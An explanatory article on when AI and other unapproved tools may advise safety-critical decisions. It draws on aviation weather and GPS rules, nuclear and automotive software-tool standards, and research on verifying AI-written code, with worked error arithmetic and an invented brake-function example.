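# Authorising AI tools as advisory aids in safety-critical decisions

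## What it means to use a tool as an advisory aid

Pilots, nuclear engineers and doctors make safety-critical decisions, which can kill or seriously injure someone if they are wrong. Regulators and professional bodies restrict what these decisions may be based on, typically to certified instruments, official data, validated methods or qualified people. They also often let people consult other tools, provided that one of the approved sources confirms a tool's output before anyone acts on it. A tool used on those terms is an advisory aid. This arrangement is older than chatbots such as ChatGPT, which now give almost anyone making such a decision access to an unapproved source of advice.

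A pilot planning a winter flight needs to know whether the route is clear of ice, which forms on an aircraft in cold cloud and reduces the lift of its wings. Since the summer of 2026, the pilot has been able to ask ChatGPT, using a connector from Jeppesen ForeFlight, which makes a flight-planning app. The connector gives the chatbot access to a subscriber's flights, aircraft profiles and weather forecasts, according to AIN's *Artificial Intelligence Powers New Jeppesen ForeFlight Features* (2026). ForeFlight offers the same connection to Claude. Suppose the chatbot answers that the route is free of ice below 9,000 feet. The pilot then opens the official forecast, in which government meteorologists mark areas of moderate icing (in a notice called an AIRMET) and severe icing (a SIGMET). The pilot goes if the forecast agrees, but disregards the chatbot's answer if the forecast shows ice at 6,000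 feet. The assistant can evaluate a flight but cannot file the flight plan, which a person must still do.

How far the law requires that second look depends on who is flying. For airlines and other commercial operators in the United States, *Approved Sources of Aviation Weather Reports and Forecasts*, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) draft for inspectors, required approved weather products for all operational decisions. It put experimental forecasting tools, and anything a pilot got from a personal handheld device, in a lower class. Private pilots have more freedom. They must become familiar with all available information about a flight but, as AOPA's *Wx Watch* pointed out, federal rules do not specify where they must get their weather. The FAA accepts that a pilot's own briefing from online sources may satisfy the rules, according to AVweb's *FAA Says Internet Preflights Better Than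 Flight Service Briefings*. So for private pilots, using the official forecast is partly a matter of good practice. After trials of several new AI assistants, iPad Pilot News' *Can AI Brief Your Next Flight?* advised readers to treat the original weather products as the official source and never to rely on a general chatbot as a primary one.

American aviation once had a much stricter version of the scheme, which is an unusually clear example. The FAA's *Aviation Weather Services* (2007) divided weather products into "primary" and "supplementary". Pilots had to base every weather decision on the primary products. They could use a supplementary product only alongside a primary one, and had to follow the primary one if the two disagreed. One supplementary product was the Current Icing Product, an hourly three-dimensional map of icing that a computer generates from radar, satellite images, pilot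 reports and weather models, with no human editing. The FAA kept the two classes in *Aviation Weather Services* (2010). ForeFlight reported on its blog that the FAA and the National Weather Service relaxed the limit on automated icing and turbulence products in January 2015, so the two-class rule no longer applies to icing.

### Tools, sources, checks and reliance

An advisory tool is one whose output may inform a decision but may not be the sole basis for it. An approved source is an instrument, data product, method or person that the rules accept as a sufficient basis for the decision, such as an AIRMET or SIGMET under the 2007 scheme. Cross-checking means comparing the tool's output with another source before acting on it. Independent confirmation also requires that the other source not share the tool's data, method or likely errors.

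A tool is unapproved when no competent authority has assessed and accepted it for the use in question. Approval is specific to a use. In November 2002, permission to use the icing map covered only meteorologists and dispatchers, and AOPA's columnist complained that pilots, who might encounter the ice, could not use it. Pilots later got the map as a supplement to the official forecast. A companion product that forecast icing some hours ahead remained restricted to meteorologists and dispatchers, according to the FAA text reproduced in Touring Machine Company's *Aviation Weather Services*. Each of these levels of permission is a tier, which sets what a tool may do, for whom, and with what checks.

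Reliance is how far the outcome depends on the tool being right, given the checks that people make in practice. Labelling a tool "advisory" does not determine how much people rely on it. For example, ForeFlight's ClearNotams feature uses AI to rewrite notams, the terse official notices about closed runways and other hazards, in plain English. The app shows the translation first, with the original one tap away, and shows the original text if the system cannot translate a notice properly. Pilots using the same app may rely on the translation very little, if they open every original, or entirely, if they never do.

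### What an authority can approve

An authority can seek some assurance about a tool's advice from the individual result, the tool itself, or the maker's process for changing the tool.

Approving the result means that someone confirms each answer for the specific flight before anyone acts on it. Because every answer is checked, approval doesn't require knowing how the tool works, and its maker can change it without notice. However, the checks must continue for as long as the tool is used.

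Approving the tool means that an authority examines evidence of its performance and then accepts its outputs for a stated use without confirming them each time. This avoids repeated checks, but the evidence describes the tool as it was when assessed, and AI products change. ForeFlight calls its connector an "Open Preview" and warns users that they may notice changes between sessions, including in the format and content of answers.

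To approve a process, the authority examines how the maker works, then accepts what the process produces within set limits. In medicine, a regulator can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device, and the maker can then make the software changes specified in the plan without a new application. A looser equivalent exists in aviation weather, where an airline can run or hire its own forecasting operation, called an Enhanced Weather Information System, and ask the FAA to approve it. The FAA examines the operation's procedures, staff, communications and data-processing equipment. Once the FAA approves the operation, its forecasts count as primary products for that airline, and no government forecaster has to endorse each one. Approving a way of producing forecasts is not quite the same as permitting continued changes to software, but in both cases the authority shifts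 its attention from the product to the producer.

### Why admit an unapproved tool, and why hesitate

One reason for a safety authority to allow an unapproved tool to inform a safety-critical decision is that approved sources have gaps. ForeFlight noted in 2015 that forecasters issue icing AIRMETs for widespread moderate icing, while the automated products covered icing hazards large and small. A small patch of ice could therefore appear on the automated map but fall outside every AIRMET. *In-Flight Icing Guidance*, from NCAR, the research centre that developed the icing products, also criticises official forecasts for typically covering more space and time than necessary, which keeps aircraft out of usable air. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of civil aviation authorities that some AI applications allow safety improvements that conventional methods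 could not achieve.

An approved source can also fail because people do not read it. AIN quotes a ForeFlight manager on the old joke about whether a pilot has really read all 300 notams for a flight, and one iPad Pilot News reader doubted in a comment thread that even 10% of pilots read every line. If that guess is close, a summary that puts a runway closure at the top of the page may help, even though the official text already includes it.

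Approval also takes time. The FAA's *AIM* (2015), its manual for pilots, listed four stages for a new weather product: sponsorship of a user need, research and controlled testing, experimental application, and operational application. Under the draft guidance for inspectors, an operator that wanted to use an unfamiliar source of weather reports had to show that it was at least as safe as the existing ones, and to supply training programmes for both the people who produced the reports and the people who would use them. The automated icing and turbulence products had been available for more than a decade before the 2015 change. An advisory tier let meteorologists, dispatchers and later pilots use the better map during those years, before the authorities were ready to accept the products without the official forecast.

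One reason to hesitate is that systems that learn from data differ from ordinary software. According to EASA, their performance depends heavily on the data, their behaviour is hard to specify in full, and a change of operating context or a model update can disrupt them. EASA adds that people may trust the output too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough on its own. A regulator may also worry that users will take permission to consult a tool as an endorsement of it.

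Another reader of iPad Pilot News reported that PilotGPT, an assistant built for pilots, proposed an altitude in odd thousands of feet for a flight from Atlanta to Dallas. Westbound flights in the United States conventionally use even thousands, so a trained pilot would see the mistake at once. A summary that leaves out a notice is more dangerous because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Pilots can find the omission only by reading the original, which the summary was supposed to spare them.

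It also matters which source prevails when the two disagree. Under the 2007 scheme, the official forecast always did. This protected pilots from a map that wrongly showed clear air. Read literally, it also required them to disregard a map that correctly showed ice where the forecast had none, although showing such ice was much of the reason for having the map. In practice, a cautious pilot could still stay on the ground.

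### The arithmetic of errors that pass a check

Take a tool that is wrong in 20 of 1,000 uses. The figure is invented, but the reasoning carries over to any other. If the cross-check catches 90% of errors, 18 stop there and 2 reach the decision. If it catches 50%, 10 reach the decision. In general,

errors reaching the decision = number of uses × tool's error rate × (1 − share of errors caught).

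The table applies the formula to three tools, each over 1,000 uses.

| Errors the tool makes | Left if the check catches 90% | Left if the check catches 50% | Left with no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |

If the maker halves the tool's errors from 20 to 10 but keeps the weaker check, 5 errors still get through. With the better check, the original tool lets only 2 through. To match that with the weaker check, the maker would have to cut the tool's errors to 4. A regulator therefore cannot judge how safe the scheme is from the tool's accuracy alone. The share of errors a check catches also varies with the attention of the person doing it, and with whether the confirming source makes the same mistakes as the tool.

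An advisory tool can make matters worse than having no tool, even though the rules forbid anyone to act on it alone. Whether it does depends partly on how many errors people would make using only the approved source. If they would make 6 in 1,000, the tool with the 90% check lowers the total to about 2, but with the 50% check it raises the total to about 10. To break even, the check must catch roughly 70% of the tool's errors. These figures ignore the few mistakes that the approved source would contribute when the check sends people back to it.

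Checks take time. If each one takes three minutes, 1,000 of them take 50 hours, and if they catch 18 errors, that is nearly three hours per error. Three hours is a short time to spend preventing an aircraft crash, but a long time to spend avoiding a slightly longer route. People under time pressure will also be tempted to shorten the check, and a shorter check probably catches less.

A check can also reject good advice. If it wrongly overrules 5% of the 980 correct answers in the example, it rejects 49 good answers to stop 18 bad ones, so most of its objections are mistaken. Similarly, if the official icing forecast marks a larger area than the ice occupies, a pilot with a correct map of a clear route cancels or flies around the area. According to AVweb's *CIP*, one aim of the improved icing map was to avoid needless diversions. False objections may also do harm by teaching people to ignore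 the check.

### Four positions and two questions of fact

Regulators, professions and toolmakers have arrived at four broad answers to the question of what should stand between a tool's output and a safety-critical decision:

- Leave the tool unapproved, and require an approved source to confirm each result before anyone acts on it.
- Let a qualified professional use the tool's advice, provided that the professional can review the reasons for it and reach a judgement of their own.
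- Approve the tool itself, and ask for more evidence the more the outcome will depend on it.
- Approve in advance the changes that the maker may make to the tool, and the method for testing them, so that permission survives an update.

The positions can overlap. EASA, for instance, accepts that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output without that verification, EASA wants the tool to be qualified in proportion to the risk.

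Much of the disagreement between them depends on two questions of fact. The first is whether people catch the tool's errors when they have the chance. If a scheme assumes they catch 90% of errors and they catch only 50%, five times as many errors get through. The second is whether the confirming source is independent of the tool, because two sources that share a mistake will agree even though both are wrong.

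## The case for confirming each result and leaving the tool unapproved

The argument for confirming each result is that a tool's mistake hurts nobody until someone acts on it. If an approved source catches the mistake first, the authority needs no evidence about the tool, because the decision still depends on people and methods it already accepts. Engineering standards for nuclear plants, aircraft and cars all apply this reasoning by letting a company use an unproven software tool in safety work if someone verifies its output.

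### Nuclear plants: verify the program or verify each result

Nuclear engineers use commercial software to calculate things like the stress in a pipe or the effect of an earthquake on a pump. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers covers such programs in paragraph 401 of Requirement 3 of NQA-1, its quality standard for nuclear facilities. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reproduces the paragraph in a checklist for auditors. Under the paragraph, engineers may either verify the program beforehand or verify its results "with the design analysis for each application". The paragraph calls for establishing both that the program solves its equations correctly within stated limits for each input and that those equations fit the physical problem.

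EPRI's *Guideline for the Acceptance of Commercial-Grade Design and Analysis Computer Programs* (2013), from the electricity industry's research institute, describes what each option involves. If engineers verify every output, the program is not the sole basis for the design, and the plant can class it as non-safety-related. They can do this by hand calculation, with a comparable proven program, or against measurements and technical literature. If they don't verify every output, the program becomes safety-related. Unless the supplier works to a nuclear quality programme, the buyer must then put it through "dedication", which means identifying its safety function, analysing how it could fail, deciding which characteristics to verify and by what criteria, and documenting the results.

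EPRI compares the choice to one in a machine shop. A shop with an ordinary drill can measure every finished part. If it cannot measure the parts, it has to prove that the drill always makes them correctly, and may need to inspect the drill bits before and after each production run.

NQA-1 also requires someone other than the designer to verify a design. For software, the verifier can work for the same organisation and, under certain conditions, can be the designer's supervisor, but a cursory supervisory review does not count.

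### Aircraft: qualify a tool only if nobody verifies its output

DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA, is the main standard for software in aircraft. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable way, but not the only one, to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. Under DO-178C, developers must carry out many reviews, analyses and tests. Qualification is formal evidence that a tool can be trusted for a stated use. A tool needs it only if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates one of those activities and nobody verifies its output.

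A companion document, DO-330, sets out five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The qualification level depends on how a tool error could affect the software and on how critical that software is, from level A (failure could be catastrophic) to level D (failure could have minor effects).

| Software level | Tool could insert an error into the aircraft's software (criterion 1) | Tool could miss an error, and its results justify dropping or reducing other work (criterion 2) | Tool could miss an error, but justifies no such saving (criterion 3) |
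|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, says that testing at the top of the scale approaches the rigour needed for level A flight software. At the bottom, the evidence mostly concerns whether the tool does what its user needs. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that TQL-4 adds a full description of the tool's functions, more detail about its architecture and verification that it meets its own requirements.

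Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, describes how a code generator can fail. If it crashes, it produces no code to install. If it writes invalid code, the compiler rejects it. Untidy comments do not affect the aircraft. The generator endangers people only if it writes code that departs from its instructions and no later step detects the error. That is a good reason to put the effort into the later steps.

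Confirming each result can also save a great deal of effort. Pothon describes a project that writes level A code with an unqualified generator, then checks it with a second generator and a comparison program. Without this check, the developer would need TQL-1 evidence to qualify the first generator. With it, the first generator needs no qualification, and the checking tools need only TQL-5 if the developer uses them solely to verify certain properties of the source code. The checking tools must be independent enough not to repeat the generator's errors, which rules out shared code libraries. Pothon offers this as a personal view because specialists in an industry forum could not agree on how to treat such pairs of tools.

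EASA applied the same principle in September 2026, when it said that AI tools might not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". It did not define "fully", and it left each area of aviation to apply its own risk-based test. EASA offered the approach as a contribution to international discussion.

### Cars: three steps to a tool confidence level

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, turns the same reasoning into a procedure. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* gives the definitions.

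1. **Tool impact (TI).** Could a malfunction in the tool introduce an error into a safety-related product, or fail to detect one? If the company can argue that this is impossible, the tool is TI1. Otherwise it is TI2.
2. **Tool error detection (TD).** How confident is the company that its process will prevent or detect such a malfunction? High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence TD2, and anything less TD3.
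3. **Tool confidence level (TCL).** The company combines the two answers:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. TCL2 and TCL3 tools do, and itemis, a software company, lists four methods for it. Which of these the standard favours depends on the risk that the vehicle function poses, which it grades from ASIL A (lowest) to ASIL D (highest). Slides from the certification company TÜV SÜD give the recommendations for TCL3:

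| Qualification method | ASIL A and B | ASIL C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence from documented past use | Highly recommended | Recommended |
| Evaluation of how the maker developed the tool | Highly recommended | Recommended |
| Validation of the tool against its intended use | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Development of the tool to a safety standard | Recommended | Highly recommended |

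The second step assesses the process around the tool, so one company can rate a tool TCL1 while another, with weaker checks, has to rate the same tool TCL3. This tempts companies to overstate their checks. Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1* warns against treating TCL1 as the goal for every tool. A company may properly use a TCL3 tool if it does the extra qualification.

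### An AI assistant writes a brake function

Suppose an AI assistant writes the function that controls when a car's anti-lock brakes ease off a wheel. The requirement, invented for this example, is that at any speed above 5 km/h the function must release brake pressure when a wheel turns more than 20% slower than the car is moving. The assistant gets the 20% right but sets the minimum speed to 5 metres per second, which is 18 km/h, so a wheel can lock between 5 and 18 km/h.

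In the first version of the process, one engineer reviews the code against the requirement, and another writes tests from the requirement without looking at the code. One test sets the car's speed to 10 km/h and the wheel's to the equivalent of 5 km/h, which is 50% slower. The function should release the pressure but doesn't, so the test fails. This exposes the unit error even if the reviewer missed it.

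The assistant could introduce a dangerous error, so ISO 26262 puts its tool impact at TI2. With thorough review and independent tests, the company can argue for high confidence in detecting such errors, which is tool error detection level TD1. Together these give tool confidence level TCL1, so the company can use the assistant without qualifying it. If the maker replaces the underlying model, the same tests will apply to the new model's output.

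In the second version, the assistant also writes the tests. It reads its own function, finds the threshold at 5 metres per second and writes one test on either side. The first checks that there is no release at 4 metres per second, and the second checks that there is a release at 6. Both pass, but 4 metres per second is 14.4 km/h, a speed at which the requirement specifies a release, so the first test records the mistake as correct behaviour. A test coverage report may still show 100%, because the two tests can run every line of the function.

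The company can no longer claim high confidence from these tests. TD2, and therefore TCL2, may be defensible if an engineer still reviews the code carefully. Otherwise, the assistant is TD3 and TCL3. Braking functions often fall under ASIL D, where the standard highly recommends validating a TCL3 tool or developing it to a safety standard. Either would be difficult for a general-purpose assistant that its maker frequently changes.

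The aviation rules lead to much the same conclusion. If the function controlled an aircraft's brakes at level A and these tests were the only verification of the code, the assistant would count as a tool that can insert an error and would need TQL-1. It could also need TQL-5 for writing the tests. Pothon gives a tool that turns test cases into test procedures as an example under criterion 3.

### What counts as verifying AI-written code

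Research on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, suggests that the unit error is a realistic worry. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) describes how models take the behaviour of faulty code as intended and write tests that confirm it. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which writing tests from faulty code cut the share of faults detected from 25% to about 14%. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, found that getting a test's expected results right remains a central challenge.

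Working from the requirement helps. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, took 10 real bugs from a Java library, described the intended behaviour in plain language and asked five models for the expected results without showing them the code. The answers matched the requirement more closely than the software's actual behaviour, though they varied a lot between bugs and between models. Because the study used so few bugs and some of the models were small or older, it is better evidence that the approach helps than of how often it will work. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that a plain-language specification improved fault detection, but not by enough to make the tests reliable, and concluded that people still need to validate the expected results.

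In the brake example, the assistant could therefore draft the tests from the requirement, as long as an engineer confirmed each expected result. The engineer would have to notice that 5 km/h is not 5 metres per second, which is easier in a one-line test than in a long function.

Automated rule checkers are cheaper than engineers, but code can pass them without being safe. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) built a coding assistant for AUMOVIO, a car electronics supplier, and used simple pattern-matching rules to compare its output with the company's production code. In C, the engineers' code broke an average of 2.45 rules per function, and the best AI configuration broke 1.22. The AI broke fewer rules because it added protective checks everywhere, which did not necessarily make its code safer. The engineers often left out a check because another part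 of the program already guaranteed the condition, which a pattern matcher cannot detect. In C++, where the rules depended more on the company's own conventions, the engineers did better, with 0.84 violations against 1.25 for the best AI configuration. Nobody tested whether the functions worked. Zinovyeva and colleagues recommend keeping the checker independent of the generator, and say the same separation would be needed if the AI wrote tests.

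Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program has certain properties. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write Java controllers for two ground robots and an underwater vehicle. Their system, FORGE, translated each program into mathematical models and ran three different proof tools on them. None of the 30 programs written in a single attempt passed every check. When the model could revise its work using the tools' error reports, all 15 runs passed within two or three rounds. In another 15 runs, the model received only compiler errors and the results of other structural checks. Every program passed those checks but failed at least one proof tool.

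Even the proof tools missed some problems. In one robot's program, only one of the three flagged a final state that had no way to handle further events. An early version of the system also produced some proof tasks that amounted to showing that "true" is true, so a program could pass without anyone proving anything about it. Wei and colleagues added an audit to catch this. They describe their results as evidence towards certification, which would also require qualified tools, validated requirements and independent review.

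A proof attempt can also end without an answer. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) reports that code written by two models for one vehicle module compiled and passed a check of its non-functional requirements, but the tool meant to prove that the code functioned correctly ran out of time. The code may still be correct, but someone would have to verify it another way.

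### The cost of checking

Confirming each result can take as long as doing the work. If an engineer has to repeat a pipe-stress calculation by hand, the software provides a second answer but saves no time. A rougher calculation is quicker but catches only large errors. Similarly, Pothon notes that aviation developers get no reduction in testing from an unqualified code generator, however carefully they verify the code, but may get one from a qualified generator.

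How often people use the tool therefore matters. Suppose that checking a result takes 2 hours and qualifying the tool takes 1,000. Confirming each result takes less time in total until the tool has been used 500 times, and qualification takes less after that. An update can mean repeating at least part of the qualification, so the comparison should use the number of uses between updates. If people use the tool 50 times between major changes, checking every result takes only 100 hours. If they use it 50 times a day, checking takes as long as qualification after 10 days.

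AI shifts this balance because producing a first draft now takes so little effort. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that verification becomes the bottleneck once code is abundant. Proof tools may ease that bottleneck somewhat. FORGE's checks took between about 2 and 15 minutes per run, excluding the time the AI spent writing. But much of the work had moved from checking code to specifying what it should do. People first had to write between 23 and 81 requirements for each system, which Wei and colleagues call a substantial effort.

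### "Fully verified" and what the tool left out

Software standards give "fully" a fairly definite meaning. According to Pothon, verifying source code under DO-178C means checking that the code meets its detailed requirements, matches the planned architecture, is verifiable, follows coding standards, traces back to the requirements, and is accurate and consistent. A reviewer can work through the list and record the result.

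A long document is harder to verify. Suppose an AI drafts a safety report containing 600 factual statements, 6 of them wrong, and a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each error. The reviewer will catch most of the errors but has only about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of catching all 6. A signature on the last page wouldn't show whether any were missed. The company could ask the reviewer to record the source that confirms each statement, which would at least show that someone looked, but making 600 records may take longer than writing the report. It would be more honest for the company to identify the statements that affect safety and claim full verification only for those.

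Checking every statement would still not reveal an omission. If an AI lists 40 hazards of a new braking system, an engineer can confirm that all 40 are real without noticing that the list omits a failed speed sensor. To find the omission, the engineer needs a separate account of what the list should contain. Software developers often have such an account in their requirements, and FORGE automatically flags any requirement that no code implements. That check will also miss any hazard that the people who wrote the requirements did not know about.

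*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes using formal rules to check data for Europe's train control system, including data that an AI has helped to prepare. The rules catch an AI's error only if someone has written a rule for that kind of error, and a mistaken rule lets errors through. The proposed system therefore tracks how much the rules cover, and people remain responsible for reviewing them. For the braking hazards, the equivalent precaution is for an engineer to list them before seeing the AI's list. This is a much better check than reading the AI's list, but it requires the engineer to do most of the original job.

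The difficulty is greatest when the tool's job is to search for problems. If an AI reviews the brake code and reports a fault on line 40, an engineer can check that line, but can confirm a report of no faults only by searching the code again. This is why DO-178C can require qualification for a checking tool even if it writes none of the aircraft's software. A team that leaves such a tool unapproved can still investigate every fault it reports, but must carry out all of its own searches even when the tool finds nothing.

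## When a cross-check is compulsory during use

The engineering standards are written for situations where someone has time to verify a tool's output before anything depends on it. A pilot flying through cloud doesn't have that time, because a satellite receiver continually updates the aircraft's position, and comparing every reading with another instrument would leave little attention for flying. American rules for satellite navigation therefore specify when pilots may rely on the receiver alone and when they must also monitor something else.

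### Why early GPS receivers were only a supplement

The FAA approved early GPS receivers for instrument flight, which includes flight in cloud, only as a "supplemental" means of navigation. The aircraft also had to carry another approved system suitable for the route, such as a receiver for VOR, a network of radio beacons on the ground. Volchansky (2009), in *Predictive RAIM for RNAV 1 and RNAV 2 Operations Using TSO-C129 GPS*, a presentation by an FAA engineer, gave four reasons for the limit:

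- The receiver's check on itself, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), was not always available, because it depends on where the satellites are in the sky.
- The FAA's equipment standard did not require a receiver to exclude a faulty satellite from its calculation.
- Other radio signals could interfere with GPS.
- Pilots planning a flight had no adequate way to predict whether RAIM would be available along the route.

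The FAA was concerned that the signal might disappear, or that it might be wrong without the pilot knowing. Poor accuracy is not on its list. Controllers on the ground also monitor the satellites, but they can take up to two hours to detect and correct a false transmission, according to the FAA's *Air Navigation*, and an aircraft can fly several hundred miles in that time.

### How a receiver checks itself

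A GPS receiver works out its position from its distance to several satellites. It calculates each distance from the time the signal took to arrive, so an error in the receiver's clock distorts all the distances by the same amount. The receiver therefore has four unknowns: latitude, longitude, height and clock error. Each satellite supplies one measurement, so four satellites are enough.

With exactly four, however, the receiver cannot detect a mistake. There is normally a position and clock error that fit any four measurements, including a set in which one satellite is wrong. Checking requires spare measurements:

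spare measurements = satellites in use − 4

With five satellites, the receiver has one more than it needs. If all five are working, a single position will fit all the measurements closely. If one is faulty, even the best-fitting position will usually leave a mismatch, and the receiver raises an alarm when the mismatch is too large. It can't identify the faulty satellite, because whichever one it leaves out, the measurements from the other four will fit some position perfectly.

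A sixth satellite solves this problem. The receiver can leave out each satellite in turn and check whether the measurements from the other five agree. If only one satellite has failed, they will agree when the receiver leaves that one out and disagree otherwise. Similarly, if two clocks show different times, at least one is wrong, and a third clock shows which.

An altimeter, which measures height from air pressure, can replace one satellite, so an aircraft with a suitable connection needs only four satellites to detect a fault and five to exclude the faulty satellite. The pilot may have to enter the current pressure setting. The FAA warns pilots not to use GPS height instead of the altimeter's, because its large errors would invalidate the check.

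Volchansky stressed that the satellites' geometry matters more than their number. If they are badly placed, a false distance from one can look much like a small change in the aircraft's position, and the mismatch may be too small to notice. By 2009 about 30 satellites were in orbit, though the system was designed for 24, and some operators asked why they should start predicting RAIM when it had never caused a problem. Volchansky answered that they had been "spoiled by success" because the extra satellites had improved availability without guaranteeing good geometry.

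The receiver can give two kinds of warning. One means that there are too few satellites for RAIM to check the position, which may still be correct. The other means that RAIM has found an inconsistency. Many tools would benefit from this distinction, because a user who sees no alarm needs to know whether the monitor has found no problem or has stopped working.

### Checking when RAIM is lost

The rule for instrument flight follows from this design. While RAIM is available, pilots using an ordinary GPS receiver need not actively monitor the second navigation system, though the aircraft must still carry it in working order. When RAIM is lost, the FAA requires them to monitor it. (Later receivers use WAAS, which adds a network of ground stations that monitor the satellites. As Touring Machine Company's *Global Positioning System (GPS)* explains, the FAA evaluates these without reliance on a second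 system.)

Suppose a pilot is flying between two VOR beacons in cloud when the GPS receiver reports that RAIM is unavailable. The GPS display still shows the aircraft on course and is probably right, but the pilot must begin following the VOR signal as well. If the VOR needle then shows the aircraft drifting left, the pilot has evidence of a GPS error that the receiver could no longer detect.

Part of the check takes place before take-off. According to Volchansky, operators who relied solely on the early receivers for certain routes had to delay, cancel or reroute a flight if they predicted a continuous loss of RAIM lasting more than five minutes on any part of it. The receivers predicted RAIM only for the final approach to an airport, so an operator using that function had to run it for a series of airports no more than 60 nautical miles apart along the route. The FAA began enforcing the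 requirement in September 2009.

The rules are stricter near the ground. As the aircraft approaches an airport, the receiver narrows the full-scale reading of its course needle from 5 nautical miles either side of the route to 1 and then to 0.3, and it tightens the RAIM setting too. If a RAIM warning appears before the final approach begins, the pilot must not descend. If it appears later, the pilot should climb away and fly the published procedure for an abandoned landing. The receiver may still display a position, but the FAA says pilots should consider it "advisory only".

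So a receiver can change tiers during a flight. It is an approved source only while its monitor works, and otherwise an advisory tool. This is more precise than permanently labelling the receiver "approved" or "advisory", but it depends on how reliable the monitor is. RAIM checks whether signals agree with one another, so it may not detect counterfeit signals that do. The FAA calls it only partially effective against such interference and warns that air traffic controllers may be the only people able to notice that the aircraft is in the wrong place.

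### Weather products: the end of a fixed ranking

The old weather rules required a cross-check whenever pilots used the icing map. Pilots had to consult the official forecast as well, no matter how recent the map was or how well it had been performing.

The FAA has since stopped ranking products as primary or supplementary in its general guidance. The 2016 edition of its circular on weather services left the two classes out of the chapter on product policy and sorted weather information into observations, analyses and forecasts. The product tables in the FAA's *Aviation Weather Handbook* (2026) list the icing map and the AIRMET without ranking one above the other.

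The 2016 circular replaced the ranking with an instruction that pilots base their decisions on "all available pertinent weather products", and the FAA keeps that wording in its current manual for pilots. This duty is wider than the old one because it applies to every product and not just the automated ones, but it is also vaguer. Pilots now have to decide what is pertinent and how to weigh it, whereas the 2007 scheme specified which second source to open and which one to follow if the two differed. The FAA points out that many new products carry their own "Precautionary Use Statement", so some of the conditions now appear with individual products instead of in the general rules.

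Commercial operators still face firm limits, but these now concern where their weather information comes from. According to *Meteorology*, a chapter of the FAA's manual, airlines must use the weather systems named in their operating permissions. A company may change the layout of government weather information without materially changing its content. If it substantially alters the information, an airline can get approval to use the result only if the company is qualified to run an Enhanced Weather Information System.

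The FAA's distinction between repackaging weather information and altering it is hard to apply to chatbots. The FAA wrote it for companies whose software treats every forecast the same way, whereas a chatbot composes each answer afresh. A chatbot resembles a repackager when it restates an AIRMET faithfully, but if it leaves out an altitude, it has altered the information. The pilot can't tell which has happened without reading the AIRMET.

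### Old pictures of moving storms

Many aircraft receive weather information by radio, including maps of rain from ground-based radar, and display it on a screen. The FAA's free broadcast service sends updated regional radar images about every two and a half minutes but can take up to 15 minutes to send an updated national one, even though the images look live.

The FAA therefore limits what pilots should use the images for. They are suitable for "strategic" decisions, which typically look 20 minutes or more ahead, such as choosing a route around a whole area of storms. They are not suitable for "tactical" decisions, which typically look less than 3 minutes ahead, such as picking a path between two storms. The broadcast should never be a pilot's only source of weather information or replace a preflight briefing.

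The limit depends on the decision. If a storm is moving at 30 knots and the picture is 15 minutes old, the storm is now 7.5 nautical miles from where the screen shows it. An aircraft flying at 150 knots covers that distance in 3 minutes, so for a decision about the next 3 minutes, the error is as large as the entire distance the pilot is considering. Over 20 minutes the aircraft travels 50 miles, and a pilot who stays well clear of the whole area can allow for an error of 7.5 miles. These speeds are only illustrative, and between the FAA's two thresholds of 3 and 20 minutes, pilots must use their own judgement.

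### Five conditions that call for a check

These cases suggest five conditions under which a user should have to consult another source before acting. The list is an inference from rules the FAA wrote for particular kinds of equipment, not as a general test.

- **The tool has no working integrity monitor.** Hand-held GPS units and receivers installed only for visual flight cannot give RAIM warnings. The FAA advises pilots who use them to cross-check their position systematically with other navigation methods, and does not authorise them for instrument navigation at all.
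- **The data may be out of date.** A pilot flying visually may use an expired navigation database, but should verify its waypoints against a current chart. The rules for instrument flight are stricter. The FAA's *Area Navigation (RNAV) and Required Navigation Performance (RNP)* (2015) barred operators from flying a procedure from a database that had expired by the date of the procedure's latest amendment.
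- **The use goes beyond what the tool was built or tested for.** Steering between storms with a delayed radar picture is one example. Another is planning a flight with the experimental forecasts that research centres publish online. The FAA warns that these can change without notice, take training to interpret and may be unsuitable for the purpose.
- **A mistake would leave little chance to recover.** When RAIM fails in cruise, the pilot watches another instrument. When it fails on the final approach, the pilot abandons the landing.
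- **Two sources disagree.** Before using a waypoint from the database, pilots should see whether its name matches the chart and whether it lies in a sensible place and in the right order. If this quick look suggests an error, they must not use the waypoint until they have verified its latitude and longitude, its type and any altitude limits.

The waypoint rule shows how to limit the effort of checking. Pilots make an easy comparison every time and a more demanding one only when the easy one fails.

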